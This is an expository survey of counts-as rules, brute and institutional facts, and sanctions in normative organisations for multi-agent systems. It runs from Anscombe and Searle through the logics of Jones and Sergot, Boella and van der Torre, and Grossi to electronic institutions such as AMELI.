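# Normative organisations for autonomous agents: counts-as rules, brute and institutional facts, and sanctions

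## Brute facts, institutional facts and the rules between them

A normative organisation is a program that supervises a group of autonomous software agents from the outside. It keeps a record of the environment they share and applies rules that classify what has happened there. If a rule classifies something as a violation, further rules change the environment in response, for instance by taking a fine out of an agent's account. Researchers at Utrecht University built programming languages around this idea in 2008 and 2009. The central device, a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C", is much older. Philosophers first used it to explain how a physical world can contain debts, marriages and banknotes. The programmers adopted the philosophers' vocabulary along with the rule, but used some of the words with different meanings.

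### Anscombe and the grocer

The word "brute" comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's article *On Brute Facts* (1958), which imagines a customer who orders potatoes and receives them with a bill, but refuses to infer a debt. The customer has been reading David Hume, for whom truth concerns either relations between ideas or matters of fact, and "I owe the grocer money" seems to be neither. Anscombe replies that the debt consists in nothing more than the order, the delivery and the bill. The word "owe" has a use only against a background of buying and selling, but a statement about the debt doesn't describe that background, just as "I gave someone a shilling" doesn't describe the currency.

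The same holds one level down. A grocer supplies potatoes by bringing them to the customer's house and leaving them there, but leaving potatoes at a house doesn't always count as supplying them, since the grocer may have arranged for someone else to collect them soon afterwards. For Anscombe, carting the potatoes to the house is a brute fact relative to supplying them, supplying them is a brute fact relative to the customer's owing money, and the debt is a brute fact relative to the customer's being solvent. "Brute" therefore describes a relation between two descriptions of events, and Anscombe leaves open whether there is a lowest level.

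The lower description makes the higher one true only "in normal circumstances", and nobody can state in full what that phrase covers. The order, the delivery and the bill might all be part of an amateur film, in which case there was no sale, even if the customer later eats the potatoes. Adding an exception for films would not solve the problem, because for each special context there could be a further one that changes how it should be understood. People manage because they look for exceptions only when they have some reason to. A rule in a program applies whenever its stated conditions hold, so its author must write in every exception beforehand, which is impossible if Anscombe is right.

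### Searle's formula

The American philosopher John Searle developed the idea into a theory of institutions. Hindriks (2009) acknowledges Searle's debt to Anscombe in *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*. Searle already used the main terms in *Speech Acts* (1969), but Butchard and D'Amico (2018) point out in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics* that he only sketched them there, as part of a reply to G. E. Moore's argument that naturalism about evaluative terms is a fallacy. He gave the fuller account in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995).

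Searle calls a fact brute if it can exist without any human institution. The sun is ninety-three million miles from the earth, for example, and would be just as far away if nobody had invented miles. An institutional fact exists only within an institution. It is objectively true that a certain piece of paper is a five-dollar bill, whatever any one person thinks, but it would not be true without the institution of money.

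Searle draws an absolute line between brute and institutional facts, whereas Anscombe's was relative. Normative organisations are closer to Anscombe, because their brute facts are whatever the program takes as given. A typical one is "the agent is on the train and has no ticket". By Searle's test this isn't brute, since a ticket is as much an institutional object as a banknote. It is brute only relative to what the program derives from it, namely that a violation has occurred.

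In Searle's account, institutional facts exist only within systems of constitutive rules, which make an activity possible. The rules of chess are constitutive because without them there would be no chess, and so no checkmate. A regulative rule governs an activity that could exist without it, as the rule to keep to the right governs driving.

Constitutive rules typically take the form "X counts as Y in context C". In Searle's stock example, X stands for the bills that a US government bureau prints, Y for money and C for the United States. Even if money is the root of all evil, it doesn't follow that these bills count as the root of all evil in the United States. Searle takes the failure of this inference as a clue that institutional facts have a mental component, in that it matters how people represent the thing. Logicians who later formalised "counts as", including Davide Grossi, had to decide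 which inferences of this sort to allow.

The Y of one rule can serve as the X of the next. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, a later summary of the theory, gets from noise to marriage in four steps:

- Making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence.
- Uttering certain English sentences counts as making a promise.
- Making a certain sort of promise counts as undertaking a legal contract.
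- Undertaking a certain sort of legal contract counts as getting married.

The first rule starts from a physical fact, and each later rule starts from an institutional fact produced by the rule before it. To handle such a stack, a program applies its rules repeatedly until nothing new follows, and the resulting set of facts is called the closure. Institutional facts also connect to others outside a single stack. Searle's salary comes from a university, is kept in a bank and goes towards income tax and credit card payments, and each of these has its own rules.

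In 1995 Searle held that a status such as being money must attach to something physical, even if only a blip on a computer disk. In Smith and Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality: An Exchange* (2003), the philosopher Barry Smith objected that nobody can buy anything with a blip, which is a record of money and not the money itself. In a later summary, Searle takes much the same view. Most money has no physical existence, the bank keeps only a representation of how much each customer has, and changing the representation changes the amount. Institutional facts in normative organisations are far more like bank balances than banknotes. Each is an entry in a record, and adding or deleting the entry is enough to make the fact hold or lapse.

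### Acceptance and stipulation

A knife cuts because of its shape and material, but a twenty-euro note can buy lunch only as long as people treat it as money. The counts-as rule can't make them do that by itself. Searle therefore requires collective acceptance, without which a status can't perform its function.

In 1995 Searle required acceptance to involve collective intentionality, a shared "we intend" that cannot be reduced to a set of individual beliefs. Two violinists playing in an orchestra share such an intention, whereas two people who happen to be practising the same piece in adjoining rooms do not, even if they play in perfect time. Hindriks (2023), in *Can There Be Institutions Without Constitutive Rules?*, notes that by 2010 Searle had dropped this requirement and regarded general acceptance as enough.

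In *Three ways of misunderstanding the power of rules*, Morin argues that if rules get their effect from spreading through a population, their logical form contributes little. As an example, Morin decrees that the upper-left key of a keyboard will from now on be called Jacqueline. The rule is well formed by Searle's standards, but it has no social consequences because nobody else will take it seriously.

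In a program, the designer writes the counts-as rule and the machine applies it, recording the institutional fact whether or not any agent has heard of the rule. The designer's stipulation replaces the acceptance on which institutional facts depend in Searle's theory.

For Searle, institutional facts carry "deontic powers" such as rights, duties and permissions, and people who recognise these have a reason to act that doesn't depend on what they want. Someone who has promised to give a talk has a reason to get out of bed, even if they would much rather stay there. In a normative organisation, however, an entry that reads "violation" gives no such reason to an agent that never accepted the institution. The agent may still have an ordinary reason to avoid the entry, if the entry would make it lose something it wants to keep.

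### Agents as closed boxes

King's Delft doctoral thesis on formal models of institutions, *Governing Governance* (2016), adopts a common definition of an artificial agent as software that can act in an environment to meet its own goals, which are often set at design time. A multi-agent system consists of such agents, and may include people or robots. Usually somebody wants the system as a whole to achieve something, but the agents' own goals may conflict with that aim. In one of King's examples, a network of phones pools locations and sound levels to detect large crowds. An agent on any one phone might instead switch off its sensors to save battery.

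If a single team writes all the agents, it can program them to cooperate. This isn't possible in an open system, where different programmers contribute the agents, the population changes, and the operator can't easily reprogram the agents or know in advance what they will be like. The practical course is to treat each agent as a closed box and work on its environment. King calls this top-down governance, in which regulations prescribe how agents should behave and rewards or punishments give them a reason to comply.

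Such regulations are norms, which *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) places between an individual and a society. A creature alone in its environment might have very regular habits, but it would not have norms. King distinguishes two ways of writing a norm. The modal form is an explicit obligation, prohibition or permission, such as an obligation for a phone company to store data about its customers' calls. The evaluative form is a counts-as rule, under which storing the data counts as compliance, or failing to store it counts as a violation.

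Normative organisations use the evaluative form, so the record shows what agents have done wrong but not what they ought to do, which has to be read from the rules. King chooses the modal form, mainly because norms about other norms become convoluted in the evaluative form.

Money and ownership exist only by agreement, as Andrighetto and colleagues observe, so they need some connection to physical things such as coins and documents before anyone can observe or change them. Violations also need a connection to something observable. The organisation has no access to an agent's beliefs or plans, so its rules can mention only what appears in the shared environment. An agent that forgot to buy a ticket gets the same verdict as one that set out to cheat, because both leave the same entries there.

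Anscombe too denied that a purely interior intention settles whether a sale took place. The surrounding context settles it, and a program can take account of that context to the extent that it records the relevant facts and has rules that use them.

### Are constitutive rules a kind of their own?

Writing a ban on fare-dodging as a counts-as rule is odd in Searle's terms. The ban is regulative, because trains and passengers can exist without it, and Searle made "counts as" the mark of constitutive rules. Morin thinks the problem is Searle's distinction, which may separate two ways of wording a rule rather than two kinds of rule. "Drive on the right-hand side of the road" easily becomes "not driving on the right counts as an infraction of the road code", and the rules of chess easily become instructions for moving a knight. Hindriks points out that Searle had already conceded in 1969 that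 constitutive rules can share the structure of regulative ones.

Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala turned this suspicion into a procedure. Their test case is a toy institution called property* (the asterisk distinguishes it from real property). It starts from one regulative rule, that whoever first occupies a piece of land has the right to use it. They then introduce the word "property*" and split the rule in two.

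- Base rule: if a person is the first to occupy a piece of land, it is that person's property*.
- Status rule: if a piece of land is a person's property*, that person has the right to use it.

"Occupy → Property\*" and "Property\* → Right" together entail the original rule, "Occupy → Right". They entail nothing more about occupation and rights than that rule does, so the new word is dispensable in principle. On this view, a constitutive rule is a regulative rule plus a definition. Hindriks and Guala (2015) therefore see continuity between simple rules of precedence and sophisticated institutions like marriage or money in *Understanding institutions*, their reply to critics.

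Searle, one of those critics, treats a regulative rule as an imperative, such as "use the land if you were there first" or "keep off if you weren't". He argues that no set of such commands contains a right, so the word "right" in the starting rule must come from somewhere else. He proposes that it comes from a constitutive rule that gives the occupied land a new status. Hindriks replies that regulative rules are not bare imperatives. "Wear a tie to a formal dinner" specifies what people should do, so it is better understood as an obligation than as a command.

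So the disagreement is about whether ordinary rules of conduct already bring rights and duties with them. Hindriks seems to be right that they do, at least for rules that a community keeps in force, since it is hard to see how a rule could be in force if nobody had a duty under it. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela raised a different objection, which Hindriks prints as an appendix. Tuomela argued that two rules may share a form and still answer different questions, one about what property is and the other about how people may use it. That is plausible, but a difference in what the rules are for does not invalidate the derivation.

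The middle term is useful in software whether or not it is dispensable. A programmer could leave out "violation" and write rules that lead straight from behaviour to penalties, but with three kinds of misconduct and the same four consequences for each, that takes twelve rules. Routing everything through "violation" takes seven, three leading in and four leading out, and a new kind of misconduct then requires one extra rule instead of four. King gives a similar reason for definitions in law. Once "personal data" has a definition, a privacy rule can use the phrase without listing everything it covers.

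### From action to sanction and back

A normative organisation connects these facts and rules in a loop. King gives the example of a norm that an agent should pay for a train ticket before boarding. Suppose an agent with 50 credits boards without a ticket.

1. The agent acts: it boards the train. Whatever reasoning led it to do so stays inside the box.
2. The action changes the brute facts. The record now has the agent on the train, with no ticket and 50 credits.
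3. The organisation judges the result. Under a counts-as rule, being on the train without a ticket counts as a violation, and this institutional fact goes into the record.
4. A sanction rule responds. It runs in the opposite direction to a counts-as rule, from an institutional fact to a brute one, and here it attaches a fine of 25 credits to the violation.
5. The fine produces a new brute fact. The agent has 25 credits left, and it picks its next action in that changed environment.

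Searle's theory has no counterpart to the fourth step and doesn't need one, because people who recognise an institutional fact can act on it themselves. In the program, a violation would sit in the record without effect until some rule turned it back into a change that an agent can notice. (The organisation could also block the boarding in the first place, which engineers call regimentation, as against enforcement by sanctions.)

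The designer must decide how the loop should handle repetition. After paying, the agent is still on the train without a ticket, so checking the same brute facts again produces the same violation and, unless the rules prevent it, a second fine. In King's version of the example, a guard throws the agent off the train if it refuses to pay. This harsher sanction also removes the brute fact that the verdict depended on.

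## Counts-as rules in logic, from Jones and Sergot to Grossi (1992–2008)

Searle's remark about money and the root of all evil is a warning against letting a machine treat a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C" as an "if ... then" sentence, even though the rule looks like one. From the 1990s on, logicians tried to state exactly which conclusions a counts-as rule supports. Their systems give different answers even in simple cases, such as whether a broken bicycle counts as a vehicle wherever bicycles do. The choice of system affects how a designer can write exceptions, prohibitions and permissions.

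### Institutional power and the counts-as conditional

The philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot came to the problem through the law. In 1992 they argued that a computer representation of law needs deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, wherever it matters that behaviour may not comply with the law. But on the view that King takes from Jones and Sergot, most rules in a legal system define concepts rather than impose obligations, and norms are secondary.

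Their article *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996) deals with rules that let people change institutional facts by performing designated acts. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard explain the link with counts-as in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*. A priest has the power to marry a couple by making certain gestures, which just means that those gestures count as marrying the couple when made in the role of priest, though not when a passer-by makes them.

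Power is also different from permission. Jones and Sergot use an example from the logician David Makinson, in which a church forbids its priests to marry a couple of mixed faith unless the couple promise to bring up their children in the church. A priest who goes ahead without the promise may face a reprimand, but the couple are still married. A logic with only obligations and permissions could express that the priest did wrong, but not that the ceremony married the couple.

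Jones and Sergot write A ⇒ₛ B for "A counts as B in institution s". In the central cases, A describes an agent's act and B describes something the institution thereby brings about. For instance, the priest's declaration counts in the church as a means of guaranteeing that the church makes the couple married.

The arrow ⇒ₛ differs from the ordinary "if" of logic, the material conditional A → B, which is false only when A is true and B is false. One problem with the material conditional is that it holds whenever A is false. If nobody ever stands on their head in the registry office, then "if someone stands on their head there, they become mayor" is true as a material conditional, even though no institution has such a rule.

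The other problem is that "if A then B" entails "if A then B or C", for any C. Sileno, Boer and van Engers quote Jones and Sergot's example of this in *Revisiting Constitutive Rules* (2018). A priest's declaration counts as a means of getting a couple married, but it would be bizarre to conclude that it also counts as a means of guaranteeing that either Nixon is impeached or the couple are married. A guarantee of one thing does guarantee that thing or another, so the conclusion isn't exactly false. But a counts-as statement is supposed to report a connection made by a rule, and no rule of the church connects weddings with Nixon.

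So Jones and Sergot gave ⇒ₛ a logic of its own, without the step from B to "B or C". They kept one bridge to ordinary reasoning:

(A ⇒ₛ B) → Dₛ(A → B)

Here Dₛ means "it is a constraint operative in institution s that". If A counts as B in s, then the constraints of s rule out A without B. The Nixon sentence does follow inside Dₛ, but only as a consequence of a constraint, not as a claim about what counts as what.

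In Jones and Sergot's logic, a counts-as rule implies the matching constraint but not the reverse, so counts-as is stronger than a constraint. Jones and Sergot acknowledge that other conditionals also hold in an institution, some because they are logically true, some because one event causes another, and some because they state what follows from an obligation. As Sileno and colleagues point out, Jones and Sergot did not define these different types. Given a list of constraints, their logic has no test for picking out the ones that rest on counts-as.

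### The normative system as an agent

Boella and van der Torre approached counts-as from the design of multi-agent systems in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*. They wanted constitutive and regulative rules in a single formalism so that a designer could make trade-offs between the two. They described the whole normative system as if it were another agent, whose beliefs were the constitutive rules and whose goals were the regulative rules.

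They say explicitly that this metaphor has limits. The "normative agent" exists only because the real agents collectively accept it, and its beliefs and goals are public, unlike a person's. Its goals are interests that the agents have delegated to it, such as avoiding accidents. The metaphor is useful because agents in such systems already predict one another's actions. An agent deciding whether to break a rule can treat the normative system as another agent and predict whether it will regard the act as a violation and impose a sanction.

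In their definition, a fact p counts as an institutional fact q in context C, for normative system n, if and only if n believes that p and C together have q as a consequence. An ordinary belief rule, such as "if a glass drops, it breaks", connects facts about the world. A constitutive belief rule has a consequence that exists only in the normative system's beliefs. For example, a fence round a field makes the field somebody's property.

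For the reasoning they use input/output logic, which David Makinson and van der Torre had developed earlier. A rule in this logic is a pair, with a condition going in and a conclusion coming out. It isn't a sentence that is true or false. The designer then chooses which ways of deriving new pairs to allow:

- Strengthening the input: from "p gives r", derive "p and q give r".
- Disjunction: if p gives r both when q holds and when it doesn't, then p gives r.
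- Cumulative transitivity: from "p gives q" and "p and q give r", derive "p gives r".
- Identity: p gives p.

Suppose the rules are "a fenced field is property" and "property is taxable". Strengthening the antecedent of the second rule gives "a fenced field that is property is taxable". Cumulative transitivity then combines this with the first rule to give "a fenced field is taxable". Deriving "a fenced field counts as a fenced field" would require identity.

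Boella and van der Torre accepted identity in an earlier model but drop it here, because counts-as is supposed to take a brute fact into a legal category, and a brute fact is not a legal category. The Nixon inference doesn't arise either, but only because they simplify the logic so that every output is a single fact or its negation. Conclusions therefore can't contain "or". The full version of input/output logic has a rule for weakening outputs, and with that rule the Nixon inference comes back.

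The middle term can be removed without loss, as with Hindriks and Guala's property\*. The same acts are violations under a legal system that forbids entering fenced fields as under one that counts fenced fields as property and forbids trespassing on property. The two systems differ when someone wants to make an exception.

Suppose people should be free to walk through fenced fields beside the river. In the system without "property", the lawmaker adds a permission to enter. In the system with "property", the lawmaker can add a rule that a fenced riverside field does not count as property. If other rules tax property or let owners sell it, those rules also stop applying to riverside fields, whereas a permission to enter would leave them in force.

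The two rules about riverside fields contradict each other, because strengthening the input turns "fenced fields are property" into "fenced riverside fields are property". Boella and van der Torre resolve such conflicts with a ranking. They look for the largest sets of rules that can apply together without contradiction and choose the set that ranks highest. If the riverside exception outranks the general rule, a fenced riverside field is not property. As Anscombe pointed out, nobody can list every exception, but a lawmaker who meets a new one can add it without rewriting the old rule.

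### Counts-as as classification

Davide Grossi, working at Utrecht with John-Jules Meyer and Frank Dignum, started from the simpler idea that counts-as statements classify things. The statement that bicycles count as vehicles in a given context places bicycles in the class of vehicles in that context. Grossi's doctoral thesis, *Designing Invisible Handcuffs* (2007), treats an institution as a context-specific terminology built from such statements. Two institutions may therefore classify the same thing differently without contradiction. For example, a bicycle can be a vehicle for the city police but not for an insurance company.

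People use "counts as" for classifications of different strengths. Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2008) separate three of them in *The many faces of counts-as*. From weakest to strongest, they are contextual classification, proper contextual classification and constitutive rules. The paper defines all three in modal logic, which evaluates a sentence across many possible situations instead of only the actual one.

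In a simple example, one object may or may not be a bicycle, a conveyance (something that transports people or goods), or a vehicle. Assume that every bicycle is a conveyance, whatever the law says. That leaves six possible situations. The city's code contains one rule, that conveyances count as vehicles.

| Situation | Bicycle | Conveyance | Vehicle | Agrees with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
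| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | no | no | yes |

The context c, "under the city's code", is the set of situations that agree with the code, namely 1, 3, 5 and 6. Three operators suffice. □c φ means that the sentence φ is true in every situation in c, □all φ means that it is true in every situation, and □out φ means that it is true in every situation outside c. The arrow → is the material conditional, and ¬ means "not".

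**Contextual classification.** A counts as B in c if □c(A → B). Bicycles count as vehicles under the code, because the only situation in c with a bicycle is situation 1, where it is a vehicle. Bicycles also count as conveyances under the code by this test, which is true but odd, since the code is not what makes them conveyances.

In **proper contextual classification**, A counts as B in c if □c(A → B) and ¬□all(A → B). The added clause requires the classification to fail in at least one situation. This excludes "Bicycles are conveyances", which holds in all six situations, but keeps "Bicycles are vehicles", which fails in situation 2.

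**Constitutive rule.** Γ (gamma) is the set of rules in the code. A counts as B by constitution in c if the rule A → B is a member of Γ, □c Γ, □out ¬Γ, and ¬□all(A → B). The two middle conditions mean that c contains exactly the situations in which every rule in Γ holds. In the example, only "conveyances are vehicles" meets all four conditions. Bicycles are vehicles under the code, but the code contains no rule about bicycles.

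Every constitutive rule is also a proper contextual classification, and every proper contextual classification is a contextual one. Sileno and colleagues summarise Grossi's use of the distinction with a similar example. Conveyances count as vehicles under a constitutive rule, and bicycles are conveyances according to general knowledge, so bicycles count as vehicles in that normative system. A law can therefore govern things it doesn't list, as when a city's ban on vehicles in its parks also covers bicycles.

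The definitions differ sharply in what they let one infer.

| Inference | Contextual classification | Proper contextual classification | Constitutive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counts as A | always | never | never |
| Transitivity: from A as B and B as C, infer A as C | valid | valid only if "A is C" fails somewhere | only if the code contains A → C |
| Strengthening: from A as B, infer "A and D" as B | valid | valid only if "A and D is B" fails somewhere | only if the code contains that rule |
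| Weakening: from A as B, infer A as "B or D" | valid | valid only if "A is B or D" fails somewhere | only if the code contains that rule |

(A rule in the code must also fail somewhere to be constitutive.)

Transitivity can fail under the proper reading, even in ordinary cases. A second town's code might class bicycles as vehicles and require every vehicle to have wheels. Under that code, bicycles properly count as vehicles, and vehicles properly count as wheeled things, because elsewhere a sledge might be a vehicle. But bicycles don't properly count as wheeled things, because they have wheels under any code. Strengthening the antecedent can also fail. A code may make conveyances in general count as vehicles, but if motorised conveyances are vehicles in every situation, no particular code makes them so.

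The Nixon inference is valid for contextual classification, and proper contextual classification doesn't reliably block it. "Bicycles count as vehicles or Nixon is impeached" still qualifies as a proper contextual classification if, in some situation, a bicycle is not a vehicle and Nixon is not impeached. Only the constitutive reading excludes it outright, since no city code contains such a rule.

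A drawback of the constitutive reading is that it depends on how the code is written. If the city adds "bicycles are vehicles" to its code as a second rule, the same four situations agree with the code as before, so the law has not changed in substance. But bicycles now count as vehicles by constitution, which they previously did not. That is the right result for a lawyer asking which clause makes something true, though it makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether a bicycle may enter the park.

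None of the three readings handles exceptions well. Under contextual classification, if bicycles count as vehicles, then so do broken bicycles and bicycles in museums, because strengthening the antecedent is valid. The constitutive reading doesn't yield a separate rule for museum bicycles, but every constitutive rule is also a contextual classification, so a museum bicycle is still a vehicle in context c. To make an exception, the designer has to rewrite the rule or change the context. Boella and van der Torre's ranked rules are more convenient for handling exceptions.

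### Norms as ascriptions of violation

So far the rules only sort things into categories. To express a prohibition, a designer needs one special category, here written *viol* for "a violation has occurred". The American logician Alan Ross Anderson had suggested in the 1950s that obligation could be reduced in roughly this way: something is obligatory if its absence necessarily brings a sanction. Grossi joined Anderson's reduction to the analysis of counts-as in *Norms as ascriptions of violations* (2011), which gives counts-as a new definition and then defines obligation by means of it. With the simpler definition of contextual classification, the translation goes as follows:

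- p is forbidden in c: □c(p → viol), or "p counts as a violation".
- p is obligatory in c: □c(¬p → viol), or "not-p counts as a violation".
- p is weakly permitted in c: ¬□c(p → viol), or "p does not count as a violation".
- p is strongly permitted in c: □c(p → ¬viol), or "p counts as no violation".

A machine that can classify can therefore also identify violations, without a separate theory of duty. The same procedure that classifies a bicycle as a vehicle then classifies a bicycle in the park as a violation. Later programs depend on this use of classification.

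In Boella and van der Torre's model, the normative system has the goal that nobody trespasses, and it adopts the further goal of treating a trespass as a violation. Judging that a violation has occurred is therefore a move in a game, which a would-be trespasser may try to predict, whereas in Grossi's version the judgement follows from the code once the facts are established.

A rule such as "a vehicle in the park counts as a violation" is constitutive only in a loose sense, like the ban on fare-dodging. According to Sileno and colleagues, the Italian legal philosopher Amedeo Conte distinguished a rule that defines checkmate from a rule that making a promise means undertaking an obligation. Conte considered only the first properly constitutive, since one can understand and make promises without the second. The park rule resembles the one about promises because it attaches a consequence to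 vehicles, which another rule has already defined. The modal definitions do not distinguish these two kinds of rule, but the distinction is not needed for detecting violations.

The translation does inherit some old puzzles, including one that the Danish philosopher Alf Ross raised for logics of obligation in the 1940s. If failing to post a letter counts as a violation, then contextual classification allows the condition to be strengthened, so that neither posting nor burning the letter also counts as a violation. This makes it obligatory to post the letter or burn it. The constitutive reading avoids the problem because the code contains a rule about posting but none about burning.

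The designer has to include any deadline in the condition that defines a violation. If "not having returned the library book" counts as a violation, the borrower is in violation from the moment of borrowing it. A condition that avoids this is "the due date has passed and the book has not been returned".

Permission is harder. Weak permission is only the absence of a prohibition. If the park rules don't mention dogs, walking a dog there is weakly permitted, and an agent can do it without committing a violation. The agent can still commit a violation while walking the dog, for example by also riding a bicycle.

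Strong permission is meant for acts that a code expressly allows. The definition above is too strong for this, because □c(dog → ¬viol) means that no situation under the code contains both a dog in the park and a violation of any kind. A cyclist with a dog would be both in violation and not in violation, so the context excludes this case, even though it may well occur in the park. The remedy is to define a separate violation for each norm. The cyclist can then violate the rule about vehicles without violating the rule about animals.

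An express permission is most useful when it overrides another rule, as the permission to enter fenced fields by the river does. Overriding requires a ranking of rules, which the classification definitions don't provide. A program that only derives violations can rely on weak permission, treating anything it doesn't find to be a violation as allowed.

### Does a raised hand classify or create?

Sileno and colleagues object that classification captures only some counts-as rules. "Bikes count as vehicles" is a definition, and nothing happens when it applies, whereas under the rule "Raising a hand during an auction counts as making a bid", raising a hand creates a bid. They suspect that earlier logicians failed to distinguish a logical condition from a process of change.

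To keep these apart, they extend Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens mark what currently holds and an event consumes some tokens and produces others. Their version has a procedural part, where a raised hand can trigger a change, and a declarative part for standing definitions such as "bikes are vehicles". They propose that institutional facts supervene on brute ones, meaning that nothing can differ at the institutional level unless something differs at the brute level. They do not conclude that the hand causes the bid the way a spark causes a fire. Rotolo has developed a logic of supervenience for normative properties, and argues that "this piece of paper counts as a five euro bill" can be normative even though it states no obligation.

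A defender of classification can separate the act from its effects. Raising the hand and bidding are the same act, so "counts as" classifies an action here just as it classifies an object in the bicycle case. Only the entry showing the highest offer is new, and a further rule about what bids do can account for it.

Herzig and colleagues, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, make a related distinction between causing and counting as. In "Jack kills Joe by shooting him", "by" marks a cause. Killing Joe may also count as murdering him, without any further physical event.

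A defender of the view that counts-as rules are classifications can also attribute institutional change to changes in the brute facts. King, Dignum and Jonker describe institutions this way in *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*. Counts-as rules ascribe institutional facts based on the current situation, and when the brute facts change, the institution moves from one social reality to the next. The rule remains a classification, which the machine applies again to the new facts.

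That works well for a passenger on a train without a ticket, who is in violation for as long as both facts hold. It works less well for the auction, because the bid must still stand after the bidder lowers the hand. The program would have to keep "this agent raised a hand at 10:02" as a brute fact and classify the whole history. A bid also lapses if someone offers more, so the condition becomes "raised a hand, and nobody has since bid higher", with further clauses for withdrawals and for the close of the auction.

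Still, such a classification must exist if Sileno and colleagues are right about supervenience. If two identical histories of brute facts, under the same rules, can never differ in their institutional facts, then the history determines whether there is a bid. Their objection is therefore stronger as an argument about representation than as a refutation of the classification view. It is more practical to store the result and update it than to write the law of auctions, debts or marriages as conditions on complete histories.

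Herzig and colleagues have a logic that stores institutional facts. It represents the world as a database of facts, and an action sets a fact to true or false. Counts-as relates one such setting to another, for an agent in a given role. For someone in the role of bidder, setting "hand raised" to true counts as setting "bid made" to true. When the hand comes down, "bid made" stays true until another rule resets it. Agents can set physical facts directly but institutional facts only through counts-as, and holding a role is itself an institutional fact. An action can also count as another because of what it causes. If pressing a button makes a robot's arm go up, and the raised arm counts as a bid, then pressing the button counts as a bid. The counts-as relation never changes in this logic, which Herzig and colleagues admit is a limitation, since real institutions amend their rules.

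Bidding and theft also differ in intention, since bidders mean to bid but thieves don't mean to acquire the status of thief. Alexander Boer, one of the three objectors, reserves "constitutive act" for an act intended to have its institutional effect, and uses "constituting act" for the wider class that includes theft. A priest exercises a power in marrying a couple, but it would be strange to say that a shoplifter has the power to commit theft, although both acts fit the form "X counts as Y". Most of the acts a normative organisation detects are more like shoplifting than like marrying a couple.

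### Counts-as rules since 2020

Several recent systems use a simpler counts-as rule than Grossi's and focus on the components around it. *Compliance checking in reified IO logic via SHACL* (2021) treats a constitutive rule as a standard first-order implication, the ordinary "if" that Jones and Sergot had rejected. This matters less in a compliance checker than in a theory of power, because a checker looks for particular facts and has no need to derive conclusions like the one about Nixon.

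It adds a way for one norm to refer to another. For example, if a manager is obliged to attend a meeting, the manager's secretary is obliged to note down that fact. The system therefore pairs the obligation to attend with a parallel constitutive rule, under which the manager is in the state of being obliged. The secretary's norm can then refer to that state as a fact. Grossi's translation replaces obligations with classifications, whereas here a classification reintroduces an obligation as something to reason about.

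Exceptions have had more attention. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses C(A, B | Y) to mean "in context Y, A counts as B". For example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, provided the person is not the manager. The context here is an extra condition on the facts, as it was for Boella and van der Torre, whereas for Grossi it is the set of situations that agree with a whole code. The thesis also uses defeasible norms, which can give way to others. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) likewise lists defeasibility among the suggested requirements for normative reasoning. It guides software that learns by trial and reward, using constitutive norms to build abstract concepts such as "safety" out of concrete ones. For example, turning right counts as proceeding, so a norm about proceeding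 also applies to a right turn.

*Obligations and permissions on selfextensional logics* (2024) rebuilds input/output logic on a wide family of underlying logics, some of which lack a usable "and" or "or". Most rules of inference then apply only where the logic has the connectives they need, but strengthening the input and weakening the output apply in every case. The result concerns norms in general, but it is awkward for counts-as because the museum bicycle and the Nixon sentence depend on these two rules.

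*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to plain programming. Each rule rewrites one symbol as another. A constitutive rule turns "signed contract" into "is employee", and a permission rule turns "is employee" into "can access office", so the same mechanism leads from a raw fact to a permission. Chaining the rules provides transitivity, and the rules don't generate new disjunctions. They determine who may enter the office, but enforcing this requires a lock or a penalty for unauthorised entry.

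## Preventing violations or punishing them in electronic institutions (1993–2007)

A counts-as rule can classify boarding a train without a ticket as a violation, but it doesn't prevent anyone from doing so. A railway can make the norm effective in two ways. It can install gates that open only for passengers with a ticket, or it can leave the platform open and send inspectors to fine passengers without one. The gates illustrate regimentation, which makes violations impossible by blocking every action that would lead to one. The inspectors illustrate enforcement, which leaves violations possible but detects and sanctions them.

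The term "regimentation" goes back to a 1993 article by Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, who later developed the logic of institutional power. In a passage that *Normative Systems* quotes, they treat law, computer systems and many other organisations alike, at a suitable level of abstraction. In practice, however, a legislature can rarely make a crime impossible, whereas the owner of a computer system can often rule out violations. Online shops do this routinely, as Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum point out in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (2007). The customer can't get the goods delivered before agreeing to pay by credit card, so to an agent the norm is simply a fact about its surroundings.

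### AMELI and its governors

The best-known regimented systems were electronic institutions, software environments such as auction houses in which agents written by different programmers interact under explicit rules. A research group near Barcelona built ISLANDER, a graphical editor in which designers draw the rules, and AMELI, a platform that runs the resulting institution. In *AMELI* (2004), Esteva, Rosell and colleagues use a market to illustrate both tools.

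The rules divide the market into scenes, such as a meeting room where a manager matches traders and a trading room where they bid. Each scene is a diagram of states connected by arrows. An arrow carries a type of message that an agent in a given role may send at that point. Agents never contact one another directly, because AMELI assigns each of them a "governor", a program that handles all its messages:

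1. The agent asks its governor to send a message.
2. The governor forwards the request to the scene manager, another program, which knows the diagram and what the agents have said so far.
3. The scene manager checks whether the message matches an arrow leaving the current state and meets any constraints attached to it.
4. If so, the scene moves to its next state and the message goes to the recipients' governors, which pass it on. If not, the governor tells the agent that the action failed.

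In one run, a buyer called BIGWire tried to submit a demand for 0 units at 18 euros. The scene manager rejected the demand because it broke a constraint.

Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, most of them at Utrecht, were designing their own language and concluded that agents in AMELI can never violate norms. In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (2008), they object that this reduces the agents' autonomy and the system's flexibility. Their description fits messages and movements between scenes, but Esteva and colleagues use "norm" to mean a rule under which earlier messages create an obligation. For example, a buyer who accepts an offer acquires an obligation to pay. The governor adds this to a list of pending obligations and deletes it when the buyer pays.

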